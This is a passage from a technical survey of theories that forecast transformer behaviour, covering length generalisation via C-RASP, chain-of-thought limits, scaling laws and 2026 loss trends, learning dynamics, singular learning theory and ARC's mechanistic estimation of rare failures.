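T(x) is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while outputting x, and **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Shai and colleagues expected a well-trained transformer to keep track of these beliefs. For a process with three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle. In one such process, Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal. They looked for a plane in the transformer's 64-dimensional activation space that matched the beliefs, and found the same fractal there.

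A flexible enough search can find almost any shape, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal appeared gradually during training. It also appeared in the other 80% of the data when they fitted the slice on only 20%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the points collapsed towards the centre of the triangle.

They also showed that the networks represent more information than they need to predict the next token. In the repeating process above, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both at the start and after "01". But after "01", the digit after next is certain to be 0, while at the start it is not. Shai and colleagues trained another transformer on a process with many such cases. Distances between the correct beliefs explained the distances between the transformer's internal representations much better (R² = 0.95) than distances between next-token predictions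 did (R² = 0.31). In this transformer, the beliefs were spread over several layers rather than contained in the last layer alone.

This is a success for a formal theory, because the fractal was a surprising prediction and it proved correct. But such a prediction requires knowing the process that produced the training data. Shai and colleagues had specified theirs, which has three states in the case of Mess3, but nobody can do that for the text of the internet. The theory also describes optimal beliefs, so it is of little help in predicting the mistakes of a network that has learned imperfectly.

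### What a fixed number of layers can compute

The theory of computation starts from the design of the transformer, which researchers do know. A transformer puts every token through the same number of layers, whether the question is easy or hard. So if it has to answer immediately, it can take only a fixed number of sequential steps, though it can do a great deal within each one.

Complexity theorists compare a transformer to a circuit. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Each gate may take a majority vote of its inputs. As Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) explain in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, a transformer that answers immediately cannot solve problems outside TC⁰. Two problems that probably lie outside TC⁰ are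 evaluating a true-or-false formula with any amount of nesting, and tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements.

The word "probably" reflects a conjecture about circuits that has been open for about 40 years, according to *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026). The limit also applies only when inputs can be arbitrarily long. The paper cites a proof that a transformer could track the five objects if its number of layers grew with the logarithm of the input's length. Doubling the input's length would then require only a fixed number of extra layers, so a model with a hundred layers might cope with every input that anyone gives it. The theorem does not give the length at which a particular model will start to fail.

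Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit in principle. Each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so a longer chain of thought allows more steps in sequence. If the chain can be any length, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can.

All these results concern what a model could do with some choice of weights, but training may never produce those weights. For example, a transformer can in principle tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s, a problem called parity that lies within TC⁰, but transformers trained on short strings tend to fail at it on longer ones. To predict what a trained model will do, a theory has to cover learning as well.

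### Forecasting success on longer inputs

One theory that does so concerns length generalisation, or success on inputs longer than any in training. It uses C-RASP, a small programming language that Andy Yang and David Chiang designed in 2024 to imitate what transformers do easily. A C-RASP program can check which token is at a position, count the earlier positions that meet some condition, add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". Transformers can count easily because an attention head that attends equally to all earlier positions computes the proportion that have some property.

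For example, a short C-RASP program can check whether brackets balance when they nest at most four deep. It checks that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones stays between 0 and 4 and ends at 0. But no C-RASP program can solve parity for strings of every length, or always find the most recent value of something, such as whether a light is on after a long record of switching.

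Copying is a borderline case. A transformer can copy a text by finding where the word it has just written appears in the original, then writing the word that follows. Researchers call the attention head that does this an induction head. The method works if no word occurs twice, and a version of C-RASP that can also refer to neighbouring positions can express it. The method fails on "the cat saw the dog", because either "cat" or "dog" could follow "the". No program in this version of C-RASP can copy arbitrary text with repetitions.

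In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied an idealized training procedure that sees every input up to half of some maximum length. From all the transformers that fit this data perfectly, it picks one that is close to the simplest, judged by such things as its number of layers, the size of its weights, and how much it attends to distant positions. They proved that if a C-RASP program exists for the task, then once the maximum length is large enough, the chosen transformer is also right on every longer input up to that maximum. Only finitely many algorithms are simple enough to be chosen, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so long enough training inputs rule out all the wrong ones.

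They also proved that some tasks fall outside this guarantee. If Alice sees the first half of an input of 2N tokens and Bob sees the second, Alice can tell Bob everything he needs to compute the second half's activations in a transformer that the guarantee covers. The length of her message grows only with the logarithm of N. But to copy the first half, Bob would need a message about as long as the half itself. No such transformer can therefore copy arbitrary inputs of every length, or add numbers of every length. This fits Bie and colleagues' finding that even leading models add less accurately as numbers get longer.

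The proof concerns an ideal procedure, not ordinary training, so Huang, Yang and colleagues tested the forecasts. They trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. On eight simple algorithmic tasks, the transformers succeeded when a program existed and failed when none did. The researchers also took 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) from earlier research, found programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the four. Measures of difficulty from older theories of computation were much worse predictors of these results.

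Finding a program, or proving that there is none, took human ingenuity. Yang, Veseli and colleagues automated this for regular languages, the languages that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. Their algorithm decides whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. It can separate languages that look almost the same, such as strings made of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" and strings made of "ab" and "aabb". Transformers generalise much better on one of these languages than on the other, and no earlier theory explained why.

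They tested the algorithm on 125 languages, training on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed close to perfect far beyond the training lengths on languages with a program, but collapsed soon after those lengths on languages without one. For each language, they had picked the model settings that did best on the longest strings, and their main results show the best of up to five successful runs. An ordinary training run could therefore do worse than the theory suggests, even on a language with a program. This selection also makes the forecasts of failure more convincing, because even the best runs failed on languages without a program.

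Some evidence also suggests that the forecasts succeed for the right reason. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translated small trained transformers into programs in a related language. An exact translation is possible under a mild assumption, but its size grows exponentially with the size of the network. They therefore removed every part that made little difference to the output, and required the shortened program to match the network's output on at least 90% of inputs. The method often produced a short, readable program, such as one that counts brackets, for networks that generalised to longer inputs, but it failed for networks that did not. The latter probably rely on more complicated computations, although the failure could also be due to a limitation of the method.

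### How long the training examples must be

The guarantee of Huang, Yang and colleagues holds once training inputs are long enough, but it does not specify that length. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can calculate, from the size of a C-RASP program, a training length that is certain to be enough, even for programs that nest their counting only two levels deep.

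For any equation in whole numbers, their proof gives a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string if the equation has a solution, and no string otherwise. If we could calculate a sufficient length, we could try every string up to that length to find out whether the equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for every equation.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved a more favorable result for transformers that round all their numbers to a fixed precision, as real hardware does. For these transformers, a training length exponential in the size of the program is always enough, and some programs need a length that great.

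In October 2026, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, added the number of examples to the calculation. For fixed-precision transformers that learn from N random strings of up to K symbols, they proved that, with high probability, the error rate on longer strings is at most

ρB / (N × a(K)).

B depends on the size of the networks, and ρ is a constant between 1 and 2. The important term is a(K), which measures how informative strings of length K are. If two transformers ever disagree, they disagree on some string of at most C symbols. If there are s different symbols, a(K) is the chance that an event with probability 1/s happens at least C times in K tries.

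Suppose there are two symbols and C is 20. At a length of 20, a(K) is the chance of 20 heads in a row, about one in a million. At a length of 40, it is the chance of at least 20 heads in 40 tosses, which is 56%. Doubling the length therefore reduces the number of examples needed for the same guarantee by a factor of about 590,000. Doubling it again reduces the remaining number by less than half, because a(K) cannot exceed 1. In Henry and colleagues' experiments, training on longer strings could also work much better than training on a larger number of short ones with the same total number of tokens.

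This is useful qualitative advice, but the numbers are not yet usable for large models. The best available values for C grow exponentially with the size of the attention heads or the vocabulary, so the formula would require impractically long examples. The formula also assumes that the training strings are random, which ordinary text is not.

### Chains of thought

A long enough chain of thought lets a transformer compute anything, but Kraus and colleagues showed that a model that learns this power from short problems has no guarantee of keeping it on longer ones. For the guarantee to apply, every step of the chain has to be expressible in C-RASP. If the vocabulary is also fixed, the chain can only solve problems in TC⁰, a limit that could already apply to a transformer that writes no steps.

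Kraus and colleagues traced the difficulty to two operations that C-RASP lacks: copying text with repetitions, and finding the most recent value of a variable. They then designed a way of writing the steps that avoids both. Each position gets its own label, or signpost, so that the model can find it even when the text repeats. The model also records changes to a variable instead of its values. If a variable starts at 0 and the record contains three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, the model can work out by counting that the variable is now 1, without finding the latest entry. They proved that, with these two devices and an unlimited supply of signposts, a transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine in a way that carries over to longer inputs.

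They trained transformers with 25 million weights on inputs of up to 30 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 60. For parity, recording changes gave reliable answers at double the training length, while an ordinary chain of thought failed. For tracking five objects, signposts worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes helped further. Kraus and colleagues also asked three existing open models, the largest with 70 billion weights, for the final values of variables in a piece of code. All three did much better when comments in the code recorded each change, a result that an engineer could use today.

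Labels might also explain an apparent exception to the theory. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues describe experiments from 2021 in which models trained to add 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones, whether they had 50 million weights or 3 billion. But models trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit ones, even though addition has no C-RASP program. The researchers who ran the experiments also tried labelling each digit with its position, and such labels change which programs are possible.

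### Forecasts for pretrained models

Most of these tests used small transformers trained from scratch on a single task. Large language models are first pretrained on billions of words, which could give them abilities that the theory rules out. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested the theory's predictions on pretrained models, using ten tasks that involved copying a string or finding the token next to a given one.

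The forecasts did poorly for Llama and Qwen models of up to 70 billion weights that were given a few examples in the prompt. The models copied strings with repetitions almost perfectly, although no C-RASP program can do this at every length. This does not contradict the theory, because the strings had at most 50 tokens, but nobody would have predicted it from the theory. The models also struggled to find the token next to the first occurrence of a repeated one, even though a C-RASP program exists for that task. They were consistently better at copying forwards than backwards, while the two are equally hard according to the theory.

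Pretraining seems to cause the difference between forward and backward copying. Predicting ordinary text often involves working out what comes after a repeated word, but seldom involves recalling what came before it. When Veitsman and colleagues removed the induction heads, forward copying got much worse and backward copying hardly changed. Removing the heads that look up the preceding token had the opposite effect.

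They then fine-tuned a pretrained model with 1.5 billion weights on each task, using inputs of up to 100 tokens, and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. This time the forecasts were right for all ten tasks. The model had perfect accuracy on the six tasks with a C-RASP program and lost accuracy on the four without one, and the difference between directions largely disappeared. The C-RASP forecasts therefore held for what this model could learn to do reliably, but not for what larger models did when prompted, which matters more to a user who only prompts a model.

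C-RASP also applies only to tasks with exact definitions. We can define exactly what it means to copy a string, but not what makes a lawyer's letter a complaint, and most approximate reasoning is about questions like the second. When there is no C-RASP program for a task, the theory can predict that a model's shortcuts will fail on longer inputs, but it does not describe the shortcuts or the wrong answers they will produce.

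Even so, the theory can help locate errors. Veitsman and colleagues asked large pretrained models to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens of scrambled mock Latin, so meaning could not help them. In copies that were nearly right, almost every error began at a token that occurs more than once in the paragraph with different tokens after it, like "the" in the sentence about the cat and the dog. Most such tokens led to no error, and the researchers found no pattern in which ones did.

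## A theory of learning and its empirical laws

The proofs about longer inputs assume an idealised procedure that picks one of the simplest transformers that fit the data. Real training instead starts from random weights, then repeats two steps many thousands of times. It measures how badly the network predicts a batch of text, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a mathematical theory of this process is emerging, which they call learning mechanics because they expect it to resemble the branches of mechanics in physics.

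### Five lines of evidence

In mechanics, forces move objects through space. In training, the data push a network through the space of its possible weights. In the simplest version, each step follows the rule

θ(new) = θ − η∇L(θ).

Here θ stands for all the weights, L is the loss (the network's average error), and ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learning rate η sets the step size. Researchers therefore know the equation of motion exactly and can record every number in it. The difficulty is that billions of weights affect one another, and nobody has a good mathematical description of the data.

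Simon and colleagues think that this complexity hides simple regularities, and they give five lines of evidence:

| Line of evidence | Example from deep learning | Parallel in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Some simplified networks have exact solutions | Networks with no nonlinear steps | The hydrogen atom |
| Networks become simpler to describe as their size goes to infinity | Infinitely wide layers | The ideal gas law |
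| Simple laws relate large-scale quantities | Scaling laws for loss | Kepler's laws |
| Training settings have separable effects | Learning rates that carry over from small models to large ones | The Reynolds number, which shows whether a flow will be turbulent |
| Different systems behave alike | Image generators of different designs that make nearly the same picture from the same random noise | Different substances that behave alike near a phase change |

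If differently built networks develop similar internals, a theory tested on one should also apply to others. But how similar two networks look depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

The theory would deliberately leave out most of the detail, because a complete description would be as complex as the system itself. It is meant to capture averages over many weights and inputs accurately, which largely determines what it can predict.

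### Learning the strongest patterns first

Removing every nonlinear step from a network leaves a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several tables of weights in turn:

f(x) = W_L … W₂W₁x.

One table could compute the same function, but a network with several tables learns it differently, because its output depends on products of weights. In 2014 Saxe and colleagues solved the training equations for such networks, assuming uncorrelated inputs, very small steps and carefully chosen starting weights. Under these assumptions, training splits into patterns that do not affect one another. Each pattern links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs, and has a strength s that depends on how closely the two go together in the data. In a table of living things and their properties, for example, the strongest pattern might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might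 separate birds from fish.

Suppose a is the strength that a two-layer network has given a pattern so far. It grows according to

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

which has the solution

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)).

Here a₀ is the starting value and τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. The factor (s − a) stops the growth once the network has fully learned the pattern. The factor a makes growth very slow at first, because each layer gets a useful signal only through the other layer, and both initially contribute almost nothing.

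If two patterns have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the network has learned half of the strong one at time 1.04τ, when it has learned less than 1% of the weak one. It reaches half of the weak one only at 3.45τ. A plot of the loss would show two separate drops with a flat stretch between them. These stages come from depth, because a network with a single layer has no factor a in its equation and would learn both patterns at the same pace.

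Anyone who knows the data and the starting weights can calculate in advance what the network will learn, in what order and when. Ordinary nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complicated ones, but no equally general equation covers them, and nobody can list all the patterns in internet text and how strong each one is.

### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

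A large training run costs too much to repeat, so engineers cannot try twenty learning rates and keep the best. If the rate is too low, the run wastes computing power, and if it is too high, the loss can rise sharply. Tuning a small model first doesn't help much by itself, because under the usual set-up the best learning rate falls as layers get wider.

A neuron in a layer of width n adds up about n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The starting weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and their sum grows only as √n. Training changes the weights in ways that tend to push the sum in the same direction, so the combined effect of these changes grows as n. If the learning rate stays the same, widening a layer from 256 neurons to 8,192 makes the effect of one step about 32 times larger.

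Greg Yang and colleagues therefore wrote the learning rate as

η = η₀ × width^c

and worked out which exponents c keep the effect of a step steady as the width grows. For the weights between hidden layers, under the widely used optimiser Adam, c is −1. A rate of 0.01 at width 256 becomes 0.01/32, or about 0.0003, at width 8,192. Other groups of weights have other exponents, and the full set of rules is the Maximal Update Parameterization, or μP. Simon and colleagues show transformers of several widths trained on the same text. Under the usual rules the best learning rate fell with width, while under μP it hardly moved.

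The derivation also explains μP's choice of exponents. Every workable set of exponents leads to one of two kinds of behaviour in very wide networks. In the "lazy" kind, each weight barely moves and the network's features stay as they were at the start, but the many tiny changes together alter the output. In the "rich" kind, the features change. Most tasks require a network to learn features, so μP uses the exponents that produce rich behaviour.

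μP is probably the clearest success of theory in practical training, since it gives a usable number for a model that nobody has trained yet. The proof applies to infinitely wide networks, however, and does not fully explain why the rule works so well at realistic widths. The rule also predicts only which setting will train the model well, and nothing about what the trained model will do.

Lazy behaviour might be more useful for predicting what further training does. Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning a language model moves its weights so little that a straight-line approximation holds:

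f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

How much training on one example x′ changes a model's output for another input x depends mainly on the product ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), but only if training does not substantially change the model's features. Engineers can calculate this product before they train, so a firm could in principle use it to estimate whether training a model on its manuals will weaken the model's refusal to give out addresses.

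The learning rate also affects the path that training takes. Near a minimum, the loss can be approximated as a bowl with curvature h, and each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 15 gives a factor of −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but ends closer to it, while a curvature of 25 gives −1.5, so each step ends further away. Steps start to move away from the bottom when the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 20 here. In experiments with three network designs, the largest curvature rose during training until it reached about 2/η and then stayed near that value. Theorists can now explain why it stops rising there, but for realistic networks they cannot yet explain why it rises.

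### Singular learning theory

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed a different approach, called singular learning theory. It considers all possible settings of the weights at once and asks how much probability a Bayesian would give each region of them after seeing n examples. The negative logarithm of this probability is, up to a constant, the region's free energy, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable:

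F = −log ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n.

The integral runs over the region, φ is the probability of each setting before any data, and w* is the setting with the lowest loss in the region. The first term favours regions that fit the data well. The second penalises complexity, and λ is the learning coefficient.

The learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly good weight settings become scarce as the required fit gets tighter. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. With a single weight w and a loss of w², these are the settings with |w| below √ε, so λ is 1/2. A loss of w⁴ is flatter near its minimum, and λ is 1/4. If ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the volume shrinks by a factor of 100 in the first case but only 10 in the second. In classical statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters. In neural networks, one can often change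 many weights without changing what the network computes, so λ can be much smaller than that, and it is a better measure of complexity than the number of weights.

The formula implies abrupt switches from one solution to another as the number of examples grows. Suppose a crude solution has a learning coefficient of 10, and a better one has a coefficient of 30 and a loss that is lower by 0.01. With 10,000 examples, the better fit lowers free energy by 100, but the extra complexity raises it by 20 × log(10,000), or about 184, so the crude solution is more probable. With 20,000 examples, the decrease is 200 and the increase is about 198, so the better solution becomes more probable.

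Two sets of experiments connect this to training. In 2023, Zhongtian Chen, Daniel Murfet and colleagues studied a tiny network that compresses several features into two dimensions. Its solutions are regular polygons with one corner for each feature the network represents. The theory predicts that a Bayesian learner would move between polygons as the data grow. Ordinary training passed through the same polygons, from high loss and low complexity to low loss and high complexity. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues later tracked an estimate of the learning coefficient while training a small transformer on text. Changes in the estimate divided training into stages, which matched changes in what the network had learned. It learned common pairs of tokens first, then longer phrases, and then formed the induction heads that copy repeated text.

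The second result is weaker evidence of prediction, because the researchers identified the stages from measurements of the run itself, and nobody had calculated in advance when the induction heads would form. The argument also has a gap, because the theorem concerns a Bayesian learner who sees more and more data, whereas an ordinary network follows one path through the weights. The claim that the two behave alike is a conjecture with some support in small networks. Simon and colleagues think this research shares their goal but uses different mathematical tools.

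### Scaling laws for loss

The laws with the most practical use so far came from measurement. For language models, the loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well the model predicts the next token. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

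Within one family of models, the loss falls along a smooth curve as the model and its training data grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known version in 2022:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its data became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computing power and lowers the loss to 1.81. Another hundredfold increase lowers it only to 1.75. Each such increase roughly halves the loss above 1.69, so steady growth in computing power should bring ever smaller improvements.

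A company can use such a law to forecast the loss of a large training run from a series of small ones. The forecast becomes less certain the further it extrapolates. When researchers at Epoch AI refitted the DeepMind data in 2024, they got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69. The losses predicted by the two fits differ by about 0.04 for the 70-billion-weight model, but by almost 0.1 for a model trained with ten thousand times more computing power. A theory that derived the exponents would help, but according to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet do this reliably in realistic settings. They compare scaling laws to the laws of physics that people found by measurement long before anyone explained them.

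### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed that AI companies use loss to compare their progress and set shared safety limits. This measure covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability given to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

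Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed these data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of training. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. The trend changed in February 2026, and the loss then fell by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Between February and November, the old trend would have given a fall of less than 0.02, while the new trend gave one of about 0.12. This acceleration is the opposite of the slowdown that standard scaling laws suggest.

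This doesn't prove that the scaling laws failed. They relate loss to model size, data and computing power, while OpenAI's chart relates it to the date. Raschka regrets the lack of a version plotted against training compute. If a company suddenly spends much more on pretraining, its models' loss will fall quickly, and the scaling laws would still hold. gw (2026) argues for roughly this explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the LessWrong forum, saying that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power within a few months.

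The chart itself offers some support for this account. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Most of the slow decline before 2026 therefore seems to be one early drop followed by a plateau. The post also raises possible measurement problems, since the test sample is small and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which can change the score.

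Better methods and data also shift the scaling curve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public training methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, better data cut the computing power needed to reach the same ability by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The constants in a scaling law describe one recipe and one body of data, and no scaling law predicts what next year's recipe will be.

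Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would leave a model's abilities uncertain. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains models to solve problems and behave as assistants. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for general capability, largely because of reinforcement learning.

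A more basic problem is that nobody has a rule for predicting particular abilities from loss. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Important mathematical results began at around 0.76 on OpenAI's scale, but no theory would have predicted that number, or that the results would be in mathematics.

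### Proposed laws of reasoning

Scaling laws describe a model's average over all text. Some researchers have looked for laws that depend on the question, which would be closer to what a user needs. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, define the complexity κ of a question as the number of elementary steps in its shortest correct solution, counted on a fixed idealised computer. They then propose two laws for an ideal reasoning model:

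reasoning length ≈ α × κ,

accuracy = exp(−r × κ).

Both α and r are constants that depend on the model. The accuracy law follows if every step has the same chance of success, failures are independent, and one failed step makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would be right on 61% of 50-step questions and 37% of 100-step ones. This is the product rule from fuzzy logic again, and it too will be wrong wherever errors depend on one another.

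Nobody can calculate κ for an ordinary question, because that would require ruling out every shorter solution. Zhang, Sun and colleagues therefore tested two consequences of the laws. The first is that models should reason longer and answer less accurately on harder questions. To test this, they wrote 40 questions in mathematics, science, language and code, and made 30 versions of each by requiring the same operation once, twice and so on. The second is that two unrelated questions asked together should take as much reasoning as the two asked separately combined, and the chance of getting both right should be the product of the separate chances. If a model gets one right 80% of the time and the other 70%, it should get both right 56% of the time. They tested this on 250 pairs of mathematics problems from different subjects.

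Most of the 11 models tested did reasonably well on the first test, though not in every domain. For DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, one of the smallest, the rank correlation between the number of operations and the length of reasoning was 0.86 in mathematics but −0.35 in language. The models generally did poorly on the second test. In a separate example, DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 1,197 tokens on a squaring problem and 817 on a problem that required finding a sum and then squaring it. It was also less accurate on the easier problem, 38% compared with 50%.

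The laws describe ideal models, so such failures count as faults in the models and don't refute the laws. This makes the laws more useful for improving models than for predicting their behavior. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models so that their reasoning lengths added up properly, the models also scored better on several reasoning benchmarks.

The two laws do not describe real models equally well. The law linking complexity to accuracy holds up well on artificial problems. *LongReasonArena* (2025) found that the expected number of reasoning steps accounted for more than 96% of the variation in accuracy for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026) found that accuracy on logic problems fell as their complexity rose, even among problems with similar numbers of premises. Both papers measured accuracy over groups of problems whose difficulty researchers could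 calculate, which is rarely possible for a question that a user types in.

The link between complexity and length is less reliable. On the logic problems with a definite answer, the correlation was about 0.6. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which models reasoned longer as puzzles got harder, up to a point, and then reasoned less, even with plenty of tokens left. Other work they cite suggests that length often reflects how close a problem is to the training data rather than how much computation it needs. The most useful length also differs between models. On true-or-false expressions in *Critical Thinking* (2025), it ranged from 26 to 2,359 tokens for GPT-4o and from 134 to 4,145 for DeepSeek-R1, depending on the version of the task. A value of α measured on one model and task would therefore be a poor guide to another.

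### A physics of learning and a biology of networks

All of these results concern averages or the course of training. They help forecast a larger model's loss, its best learning rate and, in simple cases, the order in which it will learn things. They are little help in predicting the answer to a nurse's question about one dose, because many different sets of answers have the same average loss. They also can't predict rare events, because the average would barely change if an assistant began to give a dangerous answer in one conversation in a million. A scaling law measured on one kind of text is not guaranteed to hold for another.

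Simon and colleagues accept that their theory will not cover everything. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. The theory deals in quantities such as loss, curvature and layer width, none of which measures what a text means. They point out that nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats given the brightness of each pixel, which is why people train networks to do it. Predictions about meaning would need to be stated in terms of features and circuits, which interpretability researchers identify through experiments.

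Interpretability in turn rests on assumptions that researchers mostly take for granted. Simon and colleagues hope to state four of them mathematically and find out when they hold. The first is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations (linear representability). The second is that features and circuits sit in particular parts of the network (locality). The third is that each feature or circuit matters for only a small share of inputs (sparsity), and the fourth is that networks build complicated computations from simpler, reusable ones (compositionality).

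The evidence on these assumptions is mixed. Llama 3 8B uses a small set of neurons for arithmetic, which fits locality well. Mistral 7B does not fit it well, because the model had trouble with logic problems after researchers disabled attention heads that seemed unimportant. Compositionality failed in the small transformer that had learned two facts but could not combine them, and researchers traced that failure to the training data. If theorists could derive general conditions under which these assumptions hold, interpretability researchers would know before examining a new model whether to expect a compact circuit or a computation spread across the whole network.

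## Predictions computed from the weights instead of from samples

Neither a scaling law nor ordinary testing would reveal a failure that happens once in a billion conversations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI safety, hopes to calculate the probability of such failures from a network's weights.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the idea with a detector that reads a model's output and reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent, so a catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Running the model until the detector goes off would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can instead measure how often each one holds, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

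Multiplying the probabilities is reliable only if the conditions are independent. If one strange kind of input triggers all three, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The rules for "and" in fuzzy logic give different results for the same reason. An estimator therefore needs information about how the parts of a network depend on one another, which ARC calls an explanation.

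ARC expects a full explanation of a large network to be about as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to a person. It therefore wants an algorithm that takes the explanation as input and computes an estimate, so that nobody has to be able to read it. Most interpretability research aims instead for a partial explanation that people can understand.

### Estimates deduced from structure

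A mechanistic estimate of a network's average output is deduced from the network's weights and structure. Sampling is inductive, since it relies on untested inputs resembling the tested ones.

A mechanistic estimate can be much worse than sampling when it relies on a poor explanation of the network. Suppose a network reads strings of n bits, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0. We then run it on 100 strings and get 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to give 100/2ⁿ, which is close to 0 for long strings. This is because the runs establish the output for only those 100 strings, and nothing in the analysis connects them to the rest. If the network does output 1 for every string, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator cannot give 1 without it.

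Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(X) and another computes ReLU(−X), where X is drawn from the standard normal distribution. Each neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. If we treat the neurons as independent, we estimate the average of their product as 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16. We can improve this estimate by noticing that X and −X cannot both be positive, so at least one neuron always outputs 0 and the true average is 0.

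The missing information is the covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together:

E[AB] = E[A] × E[B] + Cov(A, B).

Here the covariance is −0.16, which cancels the error exactly. We can calculate it without running any samples. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use a formula that gives the covariance of two neurons' outputs as a series in the covariance c of their inputs. For ReLU neurons whose inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, the series begins

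c/4 + c²/(4π) + c⁴/(48π) + …

In the example, c is −1. The first term alone gives −0.250, two terms give −0.170, three give −0.164, and the full series gives −0.159. This case is unusually hard because the two inputs are exact opposites. In a random network with layers of 256 neurons, the inputs of two different neurons typically have a covariance of around 0.06. The second term is then about 50 times smaller than the first, so a few terms are enough.

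### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that mechanistic estimation can always do at least as well as sampling. It calls this the matching sampling principle. Let M be a network design and θ its weights, and split the input into a context c and a remainder x, both random. The principle holds that for every M there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π no longer than roughly the weights themselves, such that

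E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)].

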